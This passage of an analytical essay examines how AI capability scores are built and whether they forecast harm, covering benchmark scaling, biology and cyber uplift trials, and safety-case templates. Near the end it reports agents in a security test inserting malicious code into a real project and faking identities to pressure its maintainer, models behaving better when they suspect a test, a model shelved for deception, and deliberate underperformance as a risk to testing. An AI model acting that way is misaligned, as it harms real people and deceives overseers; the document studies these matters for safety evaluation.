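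Scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated among the three models and also among the three people, so an analysis of either group alone would find a single component that explains all the variation in scores. Across all six, the correlation is −0.81. Whether the strong model beats the average person depends entirely on how much weight each test gets, and adding a thousand more models to the table would not change that.

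Correlations among AI models' scores may have different causes from those among people's scores. Krakauer points out that psychologists test a natural population of people, who share the same kind of brain. Developers design each new model to improve on the last one, train their models on much of the same text, and aim for high scores on benchmarks they know. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) says he thinks people have one common axis of ability and language models another, and that the two are only loosely related. He suggests that a scientist who was a bat would find that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". He expects the general factor to be much weaker if people took AI benchmarks or models took IQ tests.

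The two axes overlap. Using descriptions of difficulty that people understand, Zhou and colleagues could predict fairly well which questions a model would get right. But a 2026 version of Epoch's index, which has four axes and includes human test-takers as well as models, has no single moment when AI reaches human level. On its axis for work as an agent, the best models matched a skilled generalist around the middle of 2026. On its axis for fluid intelligence, or reasoning about new problems, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind human experts.

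### Easy questions that models get wrong

The clearest evidence of a mismatch comes from questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google collected 544 of them in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solves one version also solves the others.

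The study tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family of questions when given repeated tries. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

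Models would probably make fewer errors on easy questions chosen at random than they did on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and only if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. The exam still shows that even the best models have weaknesses that nobody would expect from their success at postgraduate science.

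It also shows that a single score can combine a model's best performance with its reliability. Someone who can check the result and try again benefits from the best performance. If a model writes a working attack on a computer 20% of the time, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. A company that wants a model to do a long job unsupervised needs reliability. If the job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error only 37% of the time. A model can therefore be dangerous in the hands of a patient attacker well before it is reliable enough to do long jobs unsupervised.

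### The curve that sets the unit

Suppose that one dimension is a good enough approximation. The second question is then whether equal steps along it represent equal gains.

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. Using a score to judge ability relies on a link between the score and whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering maths exam questions, and a second link between that and what people care about, such as being good at maths. Even when both links are loose, the person with the higher score is still probably better, but we can tell how much better only if both links are almost exact. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

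Epoch's index uses the item response formula to turn percentages into units of ability, but those units depend on the S-shaped curve used to connect ability to score. Epoch assumes a logistic curve, which is symmetrical. Suppose the best model scores 10%, 50% and 90% on a benchmark in three successive years. The table shows the gains in ability under that curve and two others, where x is ability minus difficulty.

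| Assumed curve | Score at x | Gain from 10% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 90% | Progress appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical (logistic) | 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) | 2.2 | 2.2 | Steady |
| Levels off abruptly near 100% | 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 1.9 | 1.2 | Slowing down |
| Levels off gradually near 100% | exp(−exp(−x)) | 1.2 | 1.9 | Speeding up |

The scores are the same in all three rows. Nothing in the results of this one benchmark could show which row is right.

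Combining many benchmarks helps, but only if we assume they all follow a curve of the same basic shape, which can be shifted or stretched but not bent. With the S-shaped logistic curve, for example, going from 5% to 12% must represent as much progress as going from 88% to 95% on every benchmark. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, we could stretch the top of the ability scale, bend all the curves to compensate, and predict the same scores. We could then be certain only of the models' order. Lewis doubts the assumption because real benchmarks follow the S-shape only approximately.

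He does not think the choice of curve changes the overall picture much. Models' scores on Epoch's index have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, and the graph of progress looks similar with either. The choice matters more for finer claims, such as the claim that one new model was a bigger advance than another.

### Benchmarks that change along with the models

Lewis worries more about how researchers choose benchmarks. They keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones that separate the current models, so a measure built from them partly reflects the researchers' choices.

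This could make steady progress look like an acceleration in two ways. The first involves the slope in the formula, which measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A rise in a model's score from 50% to 88% means its ability rose by 2 units if the slope is 1, but by 1 unit if the slope is 2. An analyst who estimates the slope as 1.5 when it is really 2 will overstate the gain by a third. According to Lewis, benchmarks in the index from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones, or about twice as high without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimated slopes closer together.

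The other way is a change in the mix of subjects. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than the previous one in maths and the same in writing. On an index that is half maths and half writing, it gains 5 points. If researchers have meanwhile added enough maths tests to make maths 80% of the index, it gains 8 points.

Epoch's index rose faster from about the middle of 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. At the same time, researchers were publishing many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. METR's time horizons seem to confirm the acceleration, but METR's collection combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and Lewis found that the acceleration began at about the point where the best models had finished the short tasks and were moving on to the long ones. The longer tasks may also separate models more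 sharply, because a model has to get many small steps right in a row. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a lower slope, showed no acceleration.

Lewis rightly calls this evidence "far from conclusive". Reasoning models could be a real leap in ability that happened to coincide with new tests. Checking this would require running old and new models on one fixed set of tests that covers their full range of ability, which few benchmarks do. For now, the agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons supports an acceleration less strongly than agreement between two independent measurements would.

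### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Time horizons are measured in units of equal length, but equal increases in horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis tests this by assuming that ability is proportional to the horizon. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, an increase of 426 minutes. On Lewis's assumption, this one product update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

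Counting doublings gives a much more modest answer:

log₂(719 / 293) ≈ 1.3

Going from a horizon of one minute to one of 293 minutes takes 8.2 doublings, so on this scale the new model's gain was about a sixth of that distance. Both descriptions of the minutes are correct. The measurement is also very uncertain. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 would allow a step of about 0.1 to 3.8 doublings.

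Lewis prefers doublings because of how long people take over difficult work. Studies of human response times suggest that the time someone needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

time = k × exp(difficulty − ability)

where k is a constant. A task that takes twice as long is then harder by a fixed amount (0.69 in these units), whether it takes two minutes instead of one or two weeks instead of one. More able people are faster by a constant factor. METR found, for instance, that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks from METR's own code. Few people would call them ten times as able.

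If this is right, the two best-known graphs of AI progress show nearly the same thing. Epoch's index rises in an almost straight line. Time horizons curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours, but the curve becomes a straight line when plotted in doublings. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles with about every extra 6% of METR's tasks it completes. Epoch AI estimated that a 5-point gain on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling at the time the index launched.

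The same gap between two models can look small or large depending on the scale used to report it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, eight points above GPT-6 Astra. The lead is 5% of Astra's score, but that percentage is meaningless because the index's zero is arbitrary. At 14 points a year, the lead is about seven months of progress. If the earlier relation between index points and time horizon still holds, it also corresponds to a time horizon three times as long.

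Doublings are not necessarily the true unit either. Employers pay for work by the hour, so someone interested in economic value might reasonably count a two-hour horizon as twice as good as a one-hour horizon. Lewis accepts this as a possible meaning of capability, although he thinks time horizons are only loosely connected to economic value.

### How the makers of the measures respond

Epoch AI claims less for its index than some people who quote it do. It calls the individual values meaningless by themselves and the anchor points arbitrary, and it says that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. But it maintains that a jump from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a steeper slope indicates faster progress. These two claims are the ones that depend on the assumed curve, so the disagreement with Lewis is real but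 fairly narrow. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes the work as "just an early attempt" and accepts that it needs better ways to detect accelerations, since its original method looked for a single sudden change of pace.

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version of Epoch's index that calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. This gives better-justified error margins and makes it easier to tell whether one model is ahead of another. The new version can't show that the units are equal, because its error margins assume that the curve is right.

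The new version has a weakness at the top of the scale, described in the title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a logistic curve, a perfect score would require infinite ability, so an analyst has to replace 100% with a slightly lower number. With a slope of 1, recording the same perfect score as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and recording it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

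METR warns that horizons could be very different in other kinds of work, so an eight-hour horizon on its tasks may not hold elsewhere. This caveat doesn't settle whether to measure progress in hours or in doublings.

The history of temperature, which Lewis himself discusses, offers a more hopeful reply, because measures of AI might improve as thermometers did. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so the size of a degree varied between early thermometers made with them, and scientists took a long time to develop a theory that could correct both. But that difference was slight, whereas hours and index points follow growth curves of different shapes. AI researchers also lack fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water, to check their scales against.

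People can often rank the differences between things without a unit to measure them, which gives more information than ranking the things alone. Lewis's example is that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in its level of democracy, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was larger than the gap between two models released a few months apart.

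### What needs only an order

Many decisions don't require equal steps.

| Use | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| Requiring safeguards for every model stronger than a named existing one | An order |
| Choosing the best model for a job | An order, on tests that resemble the job |
| Claiming that progress has sped up | Comparable differences |
| Staying a fixed distance below a dangerous level | Comparable differences |
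| Limiting AI to twice human ability | A true zero, with people on the same scale |

When the goal is to do more than rank models, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same subject, recommends checking the units before drawing a trend, comparing models' work side by side, and tracking milestones, usage and economic effects where possible.

Researchers often draw conclusions that a ranking alone can't support. Ho and colleagues want to use their scale to forecast capabilities, estimate how fast training methods improve and detect sudden accelerations. Detecting accelerations requires differences to be comparable across the scale. But a forecast only has to assume that a trend on a particular scale will continue, which later models can test. Fable 5.2, for example, scored higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. To conclude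 from this that AI ability itself is growing faster, we must also assume that a one-point gain near 174 represents as much added ability as one near 150.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) make both kinds of claim in *Frontier Lag*. They found that the median academic paper testing language models used a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. Their main point, that most papers test outdated or weaker models, requires only that the scale rank models correctly. But they also call the gap about 1.3 times as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and estimate that it is growing by 4 points a year. Those claims depend on a point being the same size across the scale. They sensibly used two other scales as checks, though these may share the same distortions.

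A ranking has another practical advantage over scores for setting a legal limit. Epoch recalculates all its scores when new results arrive, and it may move its anchor points. It once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. If a law set the limit at a particular score, the meaning of that limit could change even if the models didn't. Naming an existing model as the limit would avoid this problem.

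Using a named model as a threshold works only if everyone agrees on which models are stronger than it. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model stronger than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra would have been two points above the threshold on the overall index but three points below it on the software index.

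## Do human-relative scores forecast harm?

Even a scale that ranked every model correctly would be of little use for safety unless a model's place on it were connected with the harm the model might do. That harm depends on at least four things:

- capability, or what the model can do
- propensity, or what the model, or the person using it, tends to do
- access to tools, materials, money and other people
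- defences, such as secure software and checks on suspicious orders

A human-relative score is mainly evidence about capability. In a simplified form,

successful attacks = attempts × access × capability × failure of defences

Attempts are the times a person or an AI system tries to do harm, so their number depends on propensity. The other three terms are the share of attempts made with access to everything needed, the share of those in which the model can do its part, and the share of attempts meeting both conditions that defences fail to stop.

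Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and the shares are 10%, 20% and 5%, so one attack a year succeeds. If a new model raises capability from 20% to 80%, four succeed. But if its developer also cuts access from 10% of attempts to 2%, the number falls to 0.8, so there is less harm than before even though capability has quadrupled.

In real cases, the terms affect one another. A more capable model may also find ways around defences, and a famous one may attract more attackers, so harm could grow much faster than capability.

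### Virology exams

Biology allows the most direct comparison between scores and consequences, because researchers have measured both how well models do on expert exams and how much they help people in a laboratory. The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit SecureBio and two universities ran the first study with it in 2025, according to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

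The questions are hard to answer correctly by guessing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the test-taker has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Experts averaged about 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and help from colleagues.

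OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on the virology test in 2025, even on questions from their own specialities. A year later Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, up from 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model). Developers have since added the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because they could be used as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses both tests, describes the virology test as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

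### From the exam to the laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether that knowledge helps beginners (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants attempted tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

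Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. In a model that pools all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

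Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It could easily have missed a real benefit, though it is fairly good evidence that AI did not make beginners several times more successful.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between exam and laboratory results. First, experts write the exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Second, much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work.

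AI helped beginners far more when the work was done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is probably a ratio of odds rather than of scores, because it is slightly higher than the largest gain on any single test, which was about fourfold. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models often scored even higher on their own than the novices did with AI.

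The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also described internal studies in which novices with access to AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These results conflict more directly with the low completion rates in Active Site's trial, though novices can succeed at single tasks and still fail at a sequence of them. A novice with a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three.

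### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial is also a rare check on whether people can turn exam scores into forecasts. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

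| Forecasters | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. The survey included only 17 virologists, so their worse result may be partly luck.

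The same people estimated the chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised it to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled their initial estimate, presumably because an outbreak also depends on motive, materials and defences.

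### Expert-level advice without much uplift

A larger study distinguishes the quality of a model's advice from the difference that advice makes. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 people with little or no relevant education. The participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

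To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

| Type of weapon | AI-assisted work with instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
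| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model's advice was about equally impressive for chemical and radiological weapons, but only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the standard, possibly because people without the model could already find comparable chemical information. Comparing the model with an expert doesn't measure what people can find without it.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are themselves forecasts. Gupta and colleagues also report that the developer added safeguards and that a repeat of the test found no material uplift. The finding about radiological weapons therefore applies to a version the public never received.

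### Why partial progress can be misleading

People with university training in biology may be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, predicts that they will gain more from AI than beginners will, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than entirely new skills.

Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 made 6.6, but no one produced a complete protocol.

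The drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3 is real progress, but it hardly changes the chance of success. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 18 errors are equally likely and independent. The chance of avoiding all of them is

P = (1 − m / 18)^18

where m is the average number of errors.

| Average errors | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60% |

Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 notable. On these assumptions, most of the increase in danger comes after most of the errors have gone, so years of steady improvement could produce almost no successes and a few further steps could produce many. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work.

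Dangerous skills do not all improve together. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on the virology exam and on long virology tasks, but it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

Access to tools can also change faster than knowledge does. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design software, where earlier models could only explain how to use it. If laboratories become more automated, the lack of practical skill that held back Active Site's beginners will be less of a barrier, and their results will be a poor guide to what the same beginners could do in a few years.

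### Forecasting Mythos Preview

In computer security, tests are much closer to real attacks, because a model can break into a real network the same way it breaks into a practice one, without needing a person to do any physical work.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected technology and security companies (Axios, *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing*, 2026). The companies were to find and fix flaws in their software before similar models became widely available. UK AISI found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

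UK AISI had been measuring time horizons for hacking, so the general direction was no surprise, but the pace was hard to predict. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

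Over a year, doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. The same institute made these two estimates three months apart with the same method, yet the resulting forecasts for the following year differ by a factor of two. AISI did not know whether the latest jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

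Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar result by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into a special version of Epoch's capability index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. A seven-month error is modest for a technology forecast, but it would leave people much less time to repair software than they had planned.

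The general indices gave even less specific warning. Anthropic reported that progress on its own index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ends. But it calculated this after testing Mythos Preview and included the model's scores, so the index did not predict the jump. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely on the index, and a rise in the index alone would not have shown that hacking was the ability to worry about.

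General ability was still relevant. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. That fits the idea that one underlying ability supports many skills. Someone who had watched only models built for hacking would have missed these skills.

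### Finding flaws, using them and stopping attacks

Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an attack that uses it. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building attacks, but its lead at finding flaws is less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average, but the project paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

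The model found little left to exploit in curl, partly because earlier, much weaker AI tools had already searched the code. It could do far more damage to a company that has not updated its software for years. Scores against human hackers do not account for this difference between targets.

A trial with people gave much weaker grounds for concern than the tests of models alone. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues describe a trial for AISI, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. A randomly chosen half had access to AI. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices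 and 5 for people with technical skills.

The models in the trial included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Within three months of the trial's end, Anthropic was restricting a model that could carry out long attacks on its own. A trial of whether AI helps people can therefore be falsely reassuring when the next model needs much less human help. Refusals may also have lowered the results, since half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. The trial therefore measured the models with some of their defences in place.

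Capability has so far grown faster than visible harm. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. But GPT-5.5 was itself ahead of the trend, so the lack of a catastrophe after its launch is still relevant. It shows that a jump in capability need not produce an equally sudden jump in harm. A few months without a catastrophe don't show that such models are safe, though, because attackers need time to adopt new tools.

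### Exams and paid work

Another kind of test measures performance on useful work directly, rather than inferring it from exam questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. By then, o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the virology exam, and GPT-5 had received full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. Those high exam and mathematics scores did not mean that AI could replace most freelancers. A freelance project usually requires many files and many decisions, and one serious mistake can make the whole result unusable.

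Anyone who relied on the 2.5% figure would soon have been wrong. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success had risen roughly 27-fold in thirteen months, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1.

If the odds had been growing at that rate earlier too, an agent in October 2024 would have succeeded on about one project in 800. A tester with a few hundred projects would probably have seen no successes, and so could not have told slow progress from no progress. Exam scores were rising throughout, so in this case they were better evidence of the direction of progress than the work test, though they were useless for estimating the date.

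Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only eight points on Epoch's index, but it completed about twice as many projects to a professional standard. A small difference in a general score can correspond to a large difference in practice when the success rate on a task rises steeply around those scores.

Even the 41.3% success rate does not forecast how many people will lose work. A client has to check which results are good, and that may cost nearly as much as hiring a professional. If checking each result costs $20 and having a person redo each failure costs $200, a project costs about $137 on average, before the price of the AI. At a success rate of 2.5%, it would have cost $215, more than paying the person $200 to do the project in the first place. The effect on jobs also depends on prices, customers' trust and how much new work cheaper services create.

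### Ability and willingness

Capability tests are designed to find out what a model can do when asked. In July 2026, AISI saw AI agents act without being asked during a computer security challenge, which it ran with internet access turned on and safeguards against hacking turned off. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created false identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

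The behaviour was unevenly distributed across models. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models (Lagonsin 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In ten of those runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. A precise comparison would also need the number of runs for each model.

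Before the incident, Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A model with a low average across many situations can still behave very badly in an unusual one. Its propensity for misaligned behaviour is therefore hard to forecast even with tests designed to measure it, and ability scores can't replace those tests.

AISI replayed the scenario and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

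By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites reports of more deception and of trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

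Newer models behaved better in one case and worse in the other, so greater capability does not consistently make a model more or less dangerous. Training and safeguards can change how often a model attempts harm even as its capability rises. But the rate of harm is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate. Suppose an older model attempts a harmful action in 8% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those, while a newer one attempts it in only 2% of runs but succeeds in 80% of those. The older model does harm in 0.8% of runs and the newer one in 1.6%, even though the newer one tries a quarter as often.

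Whether such behaviour affects anyone depends on the model's access. Anthropic found four other incidents in which a partner's faulty set-up connected Claude to the open internet during security tests, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. In a properly closed environment, the same model with the same abilities and tendencies could not have affected outsiders. Because Claude had been told it was in a simulation, these incidents are also weaker evidence about propensity than AISI's replays, in which the model had information that the target was real.

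### Forecasts that scores can support

Human-relative scores are safest to use for forecasting the broad trend. Rising scores on virology exams, hacking tasks and general benchmarks were followed by models that could do more of the corresponding work. The order in which abilities appear is also fairly predictable. AI has tended to answer expert questions before it could finish expert projects, and to help with digital work before physical work. It would be surprising if models could guide beginners through a whole laboratory project while still failing written questions about it.

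Scores don't yet support forecasts of the date, type or size of a harmful event. AISI's estimates of the pace changed within months. Chemical and radiological advice received nearly equal ratings, but the uplift results differed. The damage from a hacking model depends heavily on who can use it and how quickly companies fix their software. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* therefore focuses on mistakes that developers, distributors and governments might make, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

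If researchers gave Active Site's tasks to new groups of beginners with each generation of models, they could see whether success in the laboratory follows exam scores, and with what delay. Forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A result of 30% would show that success had risen much sooner than they expected. METR (2026) suggests running such trials about every six months and estimates that the first would cost $1.9 million, similar to some leading biology benchmarks. It also calls for trials with teams of experts, which are harder to design but matter more for new kinds of weapon.

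Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links misuse of AI for hacking to real attacks. If it showed that break-ins rose by a predictable amount after each gain in hacking scores, after accounting for access and defences, a score could help forecast how much harm would change as well as in which direction. Developers would also have to record how often deployed models act without permission, since capability scores don't measure a model's propensity to do so.

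Catastrophes are too rare to show whether human-relative scores forecast them. If the chance of a major outbreak stayed at 0.3% a year, the average wait for one would be more than 300 years. Researchers have to learn from smaller, more frequent harms, such as fraud and break-ins, and then judge whether the relationship between scores and harm would hold for an attack far larger than any in their data.

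## Can tests show that a dangerous ability is absent?

A developer that can't forecast how much harm a model will do may still be able to show that the model can't cause a particular kind of harm. This is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. If the claim is true, nobody needs to know how the model tends to behave, what its users want or whether its safeguards work.

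An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers update them from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

### A template for cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by AISI and the research group GovAI, sets out what an inability argument would look like for cyberattacks. It starts from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and replaces it with progressively narrower claims until it reaches some that a test result could support. The table condenses the argument into seven steps.

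| Step | What the developer argues | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Divide up the risk | Cyberattack is one of several dangers and is acceptable | The list of dangers is complete, and risks that are acceptable one by one are acceptable together |
| Separate familiar attacks from new kinds | Tests deal with familiar attacks, and monitoring after release deals with new ones | The developer would notice a new kind of attack in time and would withdraw the model |
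| Choose scenarios | The model can't help with the easiest harmful scenarios | A model that fails at these is no danger in harder ones |
| Choose tasks and a passing score | The model scores too low on tasks that resemble the scenario | The tasks and the passing score reflect real attacks |
| Choose how to test | The model fails both alone and with a person's help | The set-ups cover the ways in which attackers would use the model |
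| Run the tests | The results are below the passing score | Nobody made a serious mistake in running or interpreting the tests |
| Check the elicitation | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Neither weak effort by the testers nor deliberate failure by the model hid anything |

The main example involves a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who wants to find and use flaws in the software that runs power stations or water supplies. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the test-taker has to find a string hidden in a computer system. A computer can grade them instantly, because the test-taker either finds the string or doesn't.

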